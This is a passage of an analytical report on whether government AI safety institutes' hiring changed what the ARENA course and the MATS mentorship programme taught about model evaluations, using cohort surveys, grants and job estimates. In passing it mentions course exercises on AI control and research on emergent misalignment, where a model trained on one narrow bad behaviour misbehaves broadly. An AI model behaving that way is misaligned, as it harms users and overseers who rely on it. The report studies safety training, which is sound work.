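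Evidence from job adverts is much weaker. By 2025 the institute wanted applicants who knew about evaluations, but there is no clear example of an advert that required Inspect by name. *Inspect AI*, a teaching page from the college VIPS, calls the software "a standard in AI-safety and research circles" without giving evidence. Even if that is true of AI safety organisations, it does not mean that employers treat experience with Inspect as a qualification.

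Inspect also has rivals. OpenAI released its evaluation software, Evals, in 2023. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a widely used program for running standard question sets, and Stanford University has a similar project called HELM. All of them put questions to a model and score the replies, so someone who has learned one can probably pick up another quickly. Inspect's advantages for a newcomer are that it handles agents as well as question sets and that a government institute uses it for real tests.

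Knowing Inspect's commands may also matter less than in 2024. The current documentation recommends giving its full text to a language model, which can then help write the evaluation. A programmer with a good coding assistant could produce the bird test in minutes, but would still need to know that 100 questions leave a margin of error of 8 points either way.

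## ARENA: adding evaluations to an engineering course

In September 2024, four months after the UK institute publicly released its evaluation software, Inspect, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) began teaching it in London. ARENA is a course of about five weeks for people who can already program and want technical jobs in AI safety. It covers travel, accommodation and food but pays no stipend. Participants spend most days working in pairs on coding exercises and finish with a project of their own. Teaching assistants can help when an evaluation goes wrong, which is support that people learning Inspect alone don't have.

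### The course before evaluations

ARENA's second cohort met from 22 May to 30 June 2023, so the organisers had planned the syllabus before the Taskforce had a chair. According to O'Rourke and McDougall, in *ARENA 2.0*, their report on the cohort, it covered:

- the basics of neural networks (5 days)
- transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and interpretability (8 days)
- reinforcement learning (7 days)
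- training at scale, meaning training on many processors at once (4 days)

None of those 24 days covered evaluations. OpenAI's "DC Evals" team (the initials probably stand for dangerous capabilities) still hired a participant soon after the course, so general engineering skills were enough for at least one evaluator's job. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic also asked the organisers whether anyone in the cohort might suit them.

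Not everyone found work easily. O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged that jobs at the top safety labs were rare. A former participant, who commented that alignment work had too little funding, had gone months with little or no income and expected to end up in a job making models more capable. The Taskforce was recruiting that year, but it advertised for experienced people.

O'Rourke and McDougall already wanted to teach evaluations. They thought the subject suited a coding course because much of the work is prompting models and writing scaffolding. But they left it out of the main syllabus they proposed for a third cohort, partly because they wanted to work with experts first. They also worried that good teaching material on the new subjects they were considering could help people make models more capable. They must have set out these views between July and early November 2023, because they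 were still deciding whether to hold a third cohort.

In *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) invited applications on 7 November from people who wanted to be research engineers "at leading organizations or as independent researchers". The third cohort had 11 people and met for four weeks from 8 January 2024.

### A full week from September 2024

In July 2024 ARENA invited applications for its fourth cohort and announced an extra week on evaluations. It first taught the week from 16 to 22 September. The course grew from four weeks to five, so evaluations did not have to replace another subject.

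A new team ran this cohort. ARENA lists Chloe Li, who also led the programme, and James Hindmarch as the curriculum designers, so they probably wrote most of the week's material. In their report they thanked McDougall and Open Philanthropy, but nobody at the UK institute.

The week began with threat modelling, which means working out how a model could cause harm and what a test must measure to detect it. Participants then wrote multiple-choice questions, used a language model to generate more, and learned to use Inspect. They also built AI agents, improved their scaffolding, and studied how to test them for dangerous capabilities.

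In a comment under the call for applicants, one of the organisers explained the change by describing evaluation as a fast-growing field with a growing number of jobs, both "technical safety eval roles" at AI companies and "governance roles". This is the clearest evidence that jobs influenced ARENA's syllabus, and the organiser listed AI companies first. "Governance roles" may include jobs at the government institutes, but it could equally mean policy research, and the organiser did not mention the UK institute.

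The organisers also had reasons unrelated to hiring. The same organiser wrote that evaluations can easily produce false or misleading results, and considered this an especially important reason to have a good curriculum. In their report on the cohort, the organisers wrote that evaluations had become a crucial part of AI safety and that they knew of no high-quality teaching material on them.

Only 12 of the 33 participants filled in the feedback form for the first version of the evaluations week, and they gave it 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness. Their most common complaint was faulty code. The organisers concluded that they should spend less time on writing prompts by hand and more on agents and on the software for running evaluations.

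### Contacts with the UK institute

ARENA works from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office shared with several other training programmes and Apollo Research. One member of the fourth cohort valued LISA as a place to learn what it was like to work at organisations including Apollo and the UK institute.

These contacts became more formal in the fifth cohort, which ran from 28 April to 30 May 2025. Participants in the fourth had found the end of the course abrupt, so ARENA added three careers talks, with time for questions about the job market. Two of the speakers, Joseph Bloom and Shannon Yang, worked at the UK institute, and the third, Marius Hobbhahn, was from Apollo Research. Bloom had advised most of the second cohort on their projects in 2023, before the institute was founded. He also spoke in the fifth cohort's interpretability week. Both guest speakers in the evaluations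 week came from Apollo.

The institute had a clearer influence on what the sixth cohort learned in September and October 2025. The organisers rebuilt the exercises on agents using Inspect, the institute's software, which ARENA now regarded as "the industry standard for evaluations". Speakers in the evaluations week included Hobbhahn, Cozmin Ududec of the UK institute, and Justin Olive of Arcadia Impact, which maintains Inspect Evals for the institute. But Apollo had adopted Inspect as well, so the exercises also prepared people for jobs outside government.

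The institute was less prominent in the 2026 courses. Yang gave a careers talk to the seventh cohort, but the eighth cohort's careers speakers came from Apollo and MATS. The institute's only speaker that summer was Jordan Taylor, in the interpretability week.

### What participants reported

The organisers surveyed participants at the end of each course and, from the fifth cohort onwards, asked them to rate their skill in evaluations before and after the course. The table's figures for the seventh and eighth cohorts come from ARENA's reports on those cohorts. Ratings are out of 10 unless marked otherwise.

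| Cohort | Participants | Evaluation skill, before and after | Confirmed AI safety jobs at the end | At a government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, May–June 2023 | 16 survey answers | Not taught | 1, soon after the course | 0 |
| Third, January–February 2024 | 11 | Not taught | No figure | No figure |
| Fourth, September–October 2024 | 33 | 6.0 out of 7, after only | 4 | Not published |
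| Fifth, April–May 2025 | 28 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 8, most of them arranged before the course | Not published |
| Sixth, September–October 2025 | 27 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4 | Not published |
| Seventh, January–February 2026 | 29 | 4.5 to 7.9 | None reported; 4 people in hiring processes | Not published |
| Eighth, May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 6, all arranged before the course | Not published |

Participants' self-ratings rose by about three points or more each time, but nobody checked whether those who gave themselves 8 could build a better evaluation than those who gave themselves 6. There was also no comparison group of similar people who spent the same five weeks studying at home. The starting figures are a little uncertain too, since the organisers gave the sixth cohort's starting rating as 4.2 in one place and 3.9, the fifth cohort's figure, in another.

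People's standards also change as they learn. Suppose a participant rates herself 4 before the course because she has run a few question sets. Afterwards she rates herself 7. Having learned how much she was missing, she also thinks she started at 2. The survey records a gain of three points, but by her new standard she has gained five.

Members of the sixth cohort pointed out this problem, so the organisers asked the seventh how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the eighth cohort, most thought their ratings had been accurate, a significant minority thought they had been too low, and two thought they had been too high. This suggests that changing standards did not greatly distort the averages, although it relies on participants' judgement of their own earlier ratings.

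Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone, using ARENA's exercises. For evaluations, the average ranged from 1.3 to 1.6 weeks across the five cohorts that studied them. It ranged from 2.4 to 3.7 weeks for interpretability and from 2.7 to 3.3 for reinforcement learning. By these estimates, the evaluations week saved participants an average of one and a half to three working days.

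Across ARENA's fifth to eighth cohorts, 9 of 110 participants chose evaluations as the best part of the curriculum, while 40 chose interpretability. The organisers kept evaluations anyway because they considered the skills important for AI safety work.

### Jobs after the course

ARENA has not published how many of its graduates went to a government institute. The closest substitute is the list of alumni's employers in its calls for applicants. In July 2024 the list was Apollo Research, Anthropic, METR and OpenAI. In early 2025 it was Apollo, Anthropic and METR. By June 2025 it was Apollo, METR and the UK institute, and it has stayed the same since, including in the calls for ARENA 7.0 and 9.0.

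At least one graduate had therefore probably joined the institute by mid-2025. The lists are incomplete, since the organisers removed Anthropic even though alumni had worked there. But they show that by then the organisers thought the chance of a job at the institute would attract applicants.

The number of confirmed jobs is a poor measure of ARENA's effect, because most of the eight people with offers in the fifth cohort, and all six in the eighth, had them before they arrived. For them, the course was preparation for those jobs. Hiring processes that began because of the course are better evidence. There were at least two in the sixth cohort, one in the seventh and two in the eighth.

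The counts also leave out jobs participants found later, because the organisers counted on the last day and included only jobs starting within about four months. In the fourth cohort, 24 of the 33 participants were applying for AI safety jobs or planning to, but there is no published figure for how many succeeded.

### Funding and the cost of a job

Open Philanthropy had supported ARENA since February 2023, and its grants grew quickly. It gave £100,000, probably in November 2023, and its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895 in July 2024. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave £817,200 (about $1 million), more than three times the previous grant.

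If the 2024 grant paid only for the fourth cohort, it came to about £7,500 per participant. The organisers' "2025 grant period" seems to have covered the fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts, which had 84 participants in total. If so, the newer grant came to about £9,700 per participant.

Readers of the fourth report asked whether this was good value. One commenter said it was impossible to judge the results without knowing what they had cost. The commenter also doubted the organisers' claim that ARENA was a comparatively low-cost way for people to find out whether the work suited them, saying that a hackathon run by Apart, another AI safety organisation, would do this for less.

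The organisers replied that ARENA was among the most cost-effective technical programmes in AI safety. They said it selected participants carefully and paid no stipends, that four people had gone straight into jobs, and that 24 more were pursuing jobs. They also argued that a hackathon could introduce people to the field but could not give them four weeks of training. They did not say how much the course had cost.

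A second commenter found the £245,895 grant and asked what the four people would have done without the course, and whether organisations that shared ARENA's office had hired them. Dividing the grant by four gives about £61,500 per job, less than a year's pay for a level 4 engineer at the UK institute. The cost per job could be much higher if some of the four would have found jobs anyway. It could also fall to about £15,400 if half of the 24 others eventually found jobs through the course.

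### Evaluations in the 2026 courses

The seventh cohort, in January and February 2026, followed almost the same timetable as the sixth. The organisers then made the largest expansion yet of ARENA's material. McDougall wrote a chapter on alignment science, here meaning experiments on how and why models misbehave, with five sets of exercises that each take one or two days. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in many other ways. David Quarel, the head teaching assistant, wrote new material on reinforcement learning, and Hindmarch wrote exercises on AI control.

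The eighth cohort still had a week for evaluations, from 15 to 19 June, but that week now included Hindmarch's exercises on control, so participants who did those had less time for evaluations. The organisers did not add a week for the alignment science exercises, which would take five to ten days. Evaluations therefore probably became a smaller share of ARENA's material. The plan for the ninth cohort, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November, was similar, with evaluations in the third week and control as an option for people who wanted to go further.

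ARENA also became harder to get into. It received 571 applications for the eighth cohort, up from about 370 for the seventh, and had room for about 30 people. Of the 26 who finished, 12 held or were studying for a doctorate and 8 already had experience of AI safety work. The organisers do not regard ARENA as a true entry-level programme.

Some members of the eighth cohort found the evaluations exercises less polished than those from earlier weeks. They also wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to use baselines and judge statistical significance. In the summer of 2024, before ARENA taught its first week on evaluations, the UK institute had listed statistics among the skills it wanted. Two years later, the course still seemed better at teaching people to build an evaluation than to judge its results.

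## MATS: evaluation research in a mentorship programme

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, ran summer and winter cohorts between 2023 and 2025, mostly in Berkeley, California. Its participants, formerly called scholars and now fellows, spend most of the programme on a research project, so what they learn depends mainly on who their mentor is. MATS has no syllabus like ARENA's, to which organisers could add evaluations by writing a week of exercises.

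### How mentors set the content

MATS ran its Winter 2023–24 cohort when the two institutes were starting to hire. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2024), a report by programme staff, some of whom used forum usernames, MATS's executives chose the mentors, who then picked 63 scholars from 429 applicants using their own tests. Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on an open problem and show him their progress. He trained 30 people remotely for five weeks and kept ten.

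Scholars received $4,800 a month and worked in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024, meeting their mentors at least once a week. Halfway through, each wrote a plan explaining which risk the project addressed and how it would help, and at the end they gave ten-minute talks. Fifty applied for an extension of up to four months. MATS accepted 36, of whom about 20 moved to LISA, the London office where ARENA teaches. According to MATS, by 2026 the extension lasted 6 to 12 months and about 80% of applicants got one.

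Mentors also influence the choice of project. In a survey, Rocket, Gil and colleagues found that about a quarter of scholars in the Summer 2023 cohort had complete freedom over their research direction, and another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list. The rest were somewhere in between.

A programme like this can respond to demand by adding a mentor. An evaluator who takes on three scholars brings current problems and methods, so nobody has to write teaching materials. But MATS can only offer research that suitable people are willing to supervise. For Summer 2023 its staff approached seven researchers in AI governance, and only one was interested. They approached 25 more before the next two planned cohorts, and by May four governance mentors had signed up for Summer 2024. Nearly all the mentors in Winter 2023–24 said that another scholar would take time from their own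 work. A government institute that wanted MATS to train evaluators its way would also have had to give up the time of staff it had struggled to hire.

### Evaluation projects before and after government hiring

Evaluations were already a large part of MATS when the Taskforce began recruiting. The Summer 2023 cohort started its remote training on 5 June, 13 days before Hogarth's appointment. About a third of its final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability.

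Ten of the 15 mentors behind this work had also mentored in Winter 2022–23, including Owain Evans, who worked on evaluating capabilities, and Evan Hubinger, who worked on evaluating alignment. MATS had also supported capability evaluations by Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. She is not on the mentor lists for Summer 2023 or Winter 2023–24, so she probably took part before either government was hiring evaluators.

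The share of evaluation work then fell. The table gives the programme's own figures, which count different things in different years.

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Evaluations | Interpretability | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | About 33% of projects, including demonstrations | About 20%, mechanistic only | — |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 18% of research, including demonstrations | 44% | 17% |
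| Summer 2024, as planned | — | 39 | 17% | 35% | 27% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 22% of scholars | 23% | 31% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | — | — | — |

Oversight here means supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check. The first row is the least comparable, because one project could involve both evaluations and interpretability, but the fall from a third to 18% is probably too large to be explained only by a change in counting. The fall happened between the summer when the Taskforce started hiring and the winter after the UK institute opened.

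A change of mentors partly explains this. Neither Evans nor Ethan Perez, another experimental researcher, mentored in Winter 2023–24. Nanda took ten scholars, about a sixth of the cohort, all working on interpretability. MATS's staff thought the resulting mix of research was unbalanced, and in May 2024 they planned to have less work on mechanistic interpretability and more on evaluations, oversight and control.

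MATS carried out most of that plan, but the share of scholars working on evaluations grew little. The planned share for Summer 2024 was one point lower than in the previous cohort. By Winter 2024–25 it was 22%, or 17 scholars, compared with about 11 a year earlier. One mentor with four scholars could account for most of the difference in share. Oversight and control grew much more, from 17% to 31%. MATS planned this growth before the UK institute advertised for its alignment and control teams in 2025, so it cannot have been a response to those adverts.

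The number of people trained in evaluations may still have risen with the size of the programme. Michala, Filan and Kidd (2025), in *MATS 8.0 Research Projects*, put the Summer 2025 cohort at 98 scholars, working on alignment, governance and security. If evaluations had kept their 22% share, about 22 scholars would have worked on them, but this is only an illustration that assumes the mix of mentors stayed the same.

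### Who chose the mentors

For Winter 2024–25, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted 223 scholars, but it expected to take 80. *MATS mentor selection*, by Filan and Kidd, describes how 12 outside advisers rated the applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. The staff called this a "chain of trust" because they chose the advisers, who helped choose the mentors, who chose the scholars.

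Under this system, MATS accepted 8 of the 14 applicants who worked on evaluations, compared with 7 of the 24 who worked on interpretability. Filan and Kidd listed the advisers' employers as non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers, but did not list government institutes. Ten advisers, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, later allowed MATS to publish their names. Evaluators outside government therefore had a direct way to raise the share of evaluation research at MATS, while the institutes had no obvious one.

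Institute staff were also largely absent from the early mentor lists. The 15 mentors of Summer 2023 and the 23 of Winter 2023–24 included none of the senior researchers whom the British and American institutes publicised in their first months. David Krueger gave one of the winter cohort's 12 seminars around the time he left the UK institute, a small contribution compared with ten weeks of supervision.

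The UK institute may have become more involved since. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles much of its content automatically, lists the institute, Anthropic's alignment team and Redwood Research as partners for the Summer 2026 cohort, which had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The listing is weak evidence, and it does not show whether the institute's staff supervised anyone or what they worked on.

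### What employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS's staff interviewed 31 people about whom AI safety teams needed. They had started by investigating a common claim that the field was mainly short of research leaders. The interviewees were senior researchers, heads of organisations, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts, all of whom spoke anonymously. yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is another forum username) sorted researchers into three types:

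- **Connectors** link theory to experiments and come up with new directions for research.
- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one.
- **Amplifiers** understand the research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

Companies that train frontier models wanted experienced Iterators most, because their safety teams had planned more experiments than they could run. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff also wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 wanted Amplifiers even more, to manage the people they had hired. Few employers were looking for Connectors without a strong record. One interviewee, asked if another person with big ideas would help, complained of people "who don't actually have very good ideas". Many MATS applicants nonetheless hoped to become Connectors.

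The results reported by yams and colleagues had no separate category for government institutes. The study listed governance organisations as a type of employer but left them out of the analysis because it had too little data on them. Some of the anonymous policy experts MATS spoke to may have worked at an institute. But by May 2024 the UK institute had outgrown the study's largest size class for technical safety organisations, so MATS's staff were studying the job market without separate results for one of its main new employers. A later round of interviews included government organisations, though it still covered governance work less thoroughly than technical work.

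The adverts suggest that the institutes would have given a similar answer. In 2024 the UK institute advertised for a mix of programming and experimental skills close to the description of an Iterator. Paul Christiano, the American institute's most prominent hire, fits less well, because yams and colleagues gave him as their first example of a Connector. He had the kind of record for which most employers said they would make an exception.

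One reader of the study objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they needed was like asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. This is a fair criticism, because a new organisation often begins with a Connector, and organisations that do not exist yet cannot be asked. Another reader, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, thought the study undervalued managers and research engineers. yams replied that one good manager makes room for five to ten Iterators, so a training programme needs to produce fewer managers. yams also guessed that scholars who worked on evaluations, among other subjects, could become strong research engineers, the role both governments were trying to fill.

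### What MATS changed

yams and colleagues drew three conclusions for the programme. MATS should favour Iterators when choosing scholars, avoid selection methods that screen out Amplifiers, and give Connectors time and contact with other researchers instead of judging them on quick results. None of the three concerned evaluations as a subject. An Iterator can work on interpretability or control just as well, so the study gave MATS a reason to change whom it admitted more than what they researched.

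MATS was already moving that way. For Winter 2023–24 it paid for a standard programming test, CodeSignal, but could afford it for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Two in five of the scholars it accepted had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. In May 2024 the staff said they had enough tests to screen everyone who applied to mentors requiring engineering experience. When two applicants had the same score, yams and colleagues thought the faster one was the stronger Iterator.

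*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of several cohorts' records, found that CodeSignal test scores predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of fellows' work. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. Programming ability may still matter, because mentors rated only people who got in. If many of those people had perfect scores, the test couldn't distinguish between them, and applicants who did badly on it and would have struggled never reached a mentor.

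About 2,200 people applied for Summer 2026, the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally before mentors made their choices. In the same analysis, streams (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) working on capability evaluations gave research and engineering skills roughly equal weight. High scores for soft skills slightly lowered an applicant's chances in these streams, other things being equal. This seems inconsistent with the 2024 interviews, in which growing organisations asked for soft skills. Kidd, who helps run MATS, still saw demand for them about 18 months after the study, when he told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the field's easiest opportunity.

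### Where scholars went

In early 2024, before the winter cohort's career fair, 23 scholars chose the organisations they most wanted to meet. The options included government organisations for the first time, but the top three were all companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI). One reader of the retrospective argued that most scholars would do more good at the UK or US institute, at METR or in a new organisation. MATS staff replied that scholars generally liked the idea of working at an institute but preferred to continue their current research.

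Nanda also said that the institutes and METR mainly did evaluations, which only 18% of the cohort worked on. The same reader replied that MATS chose the mentors and so influenced what its scholars were interested in. The Summer 2023 figures support the reader on this point, since nearly twice the share of projects involved evaluations or demonstrations under a different set of mentors.

Individual moves to the UK institute are easier to trace than totals. In May 2024, Kidd knew of two alumni there, who together made up about one in 15 of its technical researchers. He was in touch with both and also wanted to help the US institute with hiring. Jay Bailey, the engineer who left the UK institute to work on Inspect Evals, joined Nanda's interpretability training in Winter 2022–23 but did not get a place in the in-person programme. MATS helped him decide what to do next, but it did not train him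 as an evaluator. His move to the UK institute is more consistent with the institute recruiting people already interested in AI safety than with MATS preparing people for jobs there.

Mentors judged that 23 of 56 scholars in Winter 2023–24 could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year if they wanted one. In a survey of alumni, 3.7% said they were working to make AI more capable. The rest would have included people who were studying, looking for work or doing unrelated jobs, as well as those working on safety. Alumni chose whether to answer a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, and *MATS fellow selection* warns that successful ones were more likely to do so. None of these figures separates the two institutes from companies and non-profits. The known cases show that the UK institute hired from MATS, but they are too few to show how important an employer it was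 for MATS alumni.

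## Did government hiring cause the change in training?

ARENA did not teach evaluations when Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023, but it devoted a full week to them from September 2024. At MATS, by contrast, evaluations made up a smaller share of research in early 2025 than in the summer of 2023. The main changes to explain are therefore ARENA's new week and its use of Inspect.

Government hiring is one possible cause of the change in training. If it was the main cause, organisers would probably have changed their courses after the institutes began advertising jobs, mentioned the institutes when explaining the changes, and cut back on training when a government stopped hiring.

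But governments and programmes may have reacted to the same events. Companies needed evaluators to carry out their own safety policies, METR and Apollo Research wanted staff, and charitable funders were offering money for evaluation work. If so, some newcomers would have learned to evaluate models before either government was hiring, and others would have kept learning after one government stopped hiring.

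The institutes may also have hired mainly experienced people, leaving few junior posts compared with the number of people who finish a programme each year. Government demand would then be a poor explanation for the change in training, because organisers have little reason to train people for jobs they can't get. Hiring and training could still have had a common cause.

### The order of events

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
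|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | MATS | Mentors supervise research on evaluations |
| May–June 2023 | ARENA | Second cohort, with no evaluations |
| June 2023 | MATS | Cohort begins in which about a third of projects involve evaluations or demonstrations |
| July 2023 | UK government | Taskforce begins hiring |
| During 2023 | METR and others | They pitch safety policies based on model capabilities to AI companies |
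| 10 November 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Opens two calls for research on what language models can do |
| January 2024 | MATS | Evaluations fall to 18% of research |
| May 2024 | UK institute | Releases Inspect |
| July 2024 | Open Philanthropy, ARENA | New grant to ARENA; ARENA announces a week on evaluations |
| September 2024 | ARENA | First evaluations week |
| February–March 2025 | US government | Threatens mass dismissals at NIST, then dismisses 73 people |
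| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Closes a further call, for better capability evaluations |
| September–October 2025 | ARENA | Rebuilds its exercises on agents with Inspect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause development under set conditions |
| June 2026 | ARENA | Still teaches the evaluations week |

ARENA's change came 14 months after the Taskforce began hiring, so government demand could have caused it. But the share of evaluation work at MATS was already high before the hiring began, and fell afterwards. If government hiring had caused the programmes to change, that share should have risen.

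Company policies also created demand for evaluators, independently of government hiring. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of responsible scaling policies. A company with such a policy promises not to train or release a model with certain dangerous abilities until it has particular safeguards in place. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original policy defined levels of capability and set out the safeguards each one required. A company must test its models for those capabilities to apply such a policy, so each policy created work for evaluators.

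Funders were also asking for evaluations. Cotra (2023) announced Open Philanthropy's calls in *Two New Requests for Proposals* the week after the Bletchley summit, citing the surprisingly rapid progress of models like GPT-4. Some experts had predicted that AI would outperform human professionals at virtually every task within decades, while others expected a modest impact. Open Philanthropy (2023) thought existing benchmarks could not settle that debate and wanted new ones for AI agents. It expected to give between $300,000 and $3 million per project, over six months to two years. Four $3 million grants would have exceeded the US institute's annual budget.

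Open Philanthropy's next call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, offered between $200,000 and $5 million for harder benchmarks, better evaluation methods, and better access to models for outside testers. Anyone could apply. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, said that companies were deploying models faster than anyone could evaluate their risks, and that this caused difficulty for policymakers. By 2025, governments may therefore have influenced evaluators indirectly, by giving funders a reason to pay for better tests.

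Funders may have had less influence on ARENA's decision to teach evaluations than the timing suggests. Open Philanthropy made its 2024 grant in the month ARENA announced the evaluations week, but it described the purpose as improving people's machine learning engineering so that they could work on alignment, and did not mention evaluations. The organisers had already wanted to teach the subject in 2023, partly because it suited a coding course. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* similarly calls evaluations "an unusually easy type of research to get started with". This is partly a warning, because the easy start can hide how difficult it is to make a good evaluation.

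The UK institute released Inspect two months before ARENA announced the new week, and the tool probably made the subject easier to teach. The organisers might have used other software, but the institute probably influenced the course more by giving away a tool than by advertising jobs.

### Junior posts and the number of graduates

Neither institute has published the number of junior posts it fills, so any comparison with the programmes depends on assumptions. Here a junior post is one that someone could get as a first job in AI safety, straight after a programme. The estimate assumes that:

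- the UK institute's technical team grew steadily from 30 in May 2024 to 100 in July 2026, which adds about 32 people a year to an average team of 65
- the US team stayed at 30, a guess based on its budget, and hired only to replace people who left
- the same share of staff left each institute every year

The rest of the uncertainty is in how many people left and how many of their replacements were newcomers.

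| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff leaving each year | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| UK technical posts filled per year | 39 | 49 | 65 |
| Share of UK posts that are junior | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **UK junior posts per year** | **4** | **12** | **32** |
| US technical posts filled per year | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Share of US posts that are junior | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| **US junior posts per year** | **0** | **1** | **4** |
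| **Total junior posts per year** | **4** | **13** | **36** |

The two ARENA cohorts of 2025 had 55 participants, and the MATS cohorts of Winter 2024–25 and Summer 2025 had 175, for a total of 230. The total includes some people twice, because ARENA reports that some of its alumni went on to MATS, but it leaves out LASR Labs and every other programme.

The middle estimate is one junior government post for every 18 people who finished ARENA or MATS, and the high estimate is one for every six. The high estimate is probably too high, since the UK institute wanted experience even in its more junior recruits, and people from universities and software companies applied for the same jobs.

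Government demand looks more important among people who specialised in evaluations. MATS had 17 such scholars in Winter 2024–25 and perhaps 22 the next summer. Thirteen posts would be about one for every three scholars across the two cohorts. That is enough to influence a scholar choosing between evaluations and interpretability, but it can't explain why the programmes grew.

The institutes were also large employers for the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The UK institute's 32 would be nearly a third of the average increase of about 100 a year. The author estimated each organisation's size from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. One reader suggested that the 2025 total might be 50% to 100% too low, because the author had revised past figures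 upwards. If the yearly increase is too low by the same proportion, the UK institute's share would be between 16% and 21%.

The UK institute could be a major employer and still offer little to newcomers, and other employers also offered them little. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, found that AI safety organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired people who needed little supervision. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers wanted people who could "hit the ground running". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of evidence on hiring, describes strong programmes for young researchers but a shortage of people to mentor them.

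The idea that newcomers were in demand elsewhere is only partly right. Teichman found that the companies making frontier models usually filled engineering jobs on their products from inside, but would consider outsiders for safety research if they had particular expertise, for example in evaluations. This fits the explanation ARENA's organiser gave in 2024, in which evaluation jobs at AI companies came first. Besides teaching skills, programmes help employers judge candidates. A mentor learns more about someone by working with them for several months than by interviewing them, and Teichman's interviewees relied heavily on recommendations from people they trusted.

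The programmes could grow even if most employers wanted experienced people, because graduates and their employers don't pay for these courses. ARENA is free and depends on grants, so it can keep growing while funders support it and people apply, even if its graduates face a difficult job market. A comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* said that employers had to sort through increasing numbers of applications, some written with AI, and that applicants might together spend thousands of hours applying for a single job.

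### What happened when American hiring shrank

The threatened dismissals at NIST in early 2025 were the closest thing to an experiment on this question. If demand from the American government had been sustaining the teaching of evaluations, programmes should have taught evaluations less afterwards or attracted fewer applicants.

There is no sign that training programmes shrank in 2025 as US government hiring weakened. Open Philanthropy kept its call for evaluation projects open until 1 April, while staff at the US institute were waiting to learn whether they would keep their jobs. ARENA taught evaluations again in May and used Inspect more heavily in the autumn. The number of MATS scholars rose from 77 in the winter to 98 in the summer. In 2026, when the US centre was advertising few posts and then none, applications to ARENA rose from about 370 for the seventh cohort to 571 for the eighth.

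This is weaker evidence against government demand as the cause than it looks. ARENA teaches in London, where the UK institute was still hiring, and many of its participants couldn't apply for American government jobs because they weren't US citizens. The American team was also small, so closing it entirely would have removed only a few junior posts a year. MATS would be a better test because most of its scholars work in Berkeley, but it hasn't published what share of its Summer 2025 research involved evaluations. It may also have chosen that summer's mentors before anyone knew what would happen at NIST.

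The UK offers no comparable test because its institute grew throughout the period. In November 2026, the institute's careers page listed no open technical research posts. If that lasts, the 2027 courses will show more about how much ARENA depends on the UK institute than the 2025 courses showed about its dependence on the American one.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not meet its own safety conditions, which gives a similar test of the common-cause explanation. If company policies were the main reason to train evaluators, organisers now had less reason to do so. ARENA still taught its evaluations week in June, although four months is a short time to change a course. Anthropic also still needed evaluators. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the new policy wrote that the company wanted outside evaluators to judge AI companies'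 safety cases and comment on them publicly.

### Where evaluators came from

At first, government hiring mostly moved existing evaluators into new jobs rather than adding to their number. The Taskforce drew heavily on existing AI safety organisations, and Christiano and Irving already worked in the field. These recruits would very likely have done safety research elsewhere.

From 2024 the UK institute also sought specialists from outside AI, such as biologists and security researchers. These hires increased the number of evaluators but left their old fields with fewer specialists. Neither institute has published a breakdown of its staff by previous employer, so it is impossible to say whether these hires outnumbered recruits from within AI.

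The programmes also mostly built on skills that people already had. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues thought MATS could more reliably select people who were "90 percent of the way there" than train even a fast learner from scratch. They estimated that a good experimental researcher from outside AI safety might need six months or more of study to become useful in the field. A five-week course is too short for that, so neither ARENA nor a government job advert could quickly turn large numbers of outsiders into evaluators.

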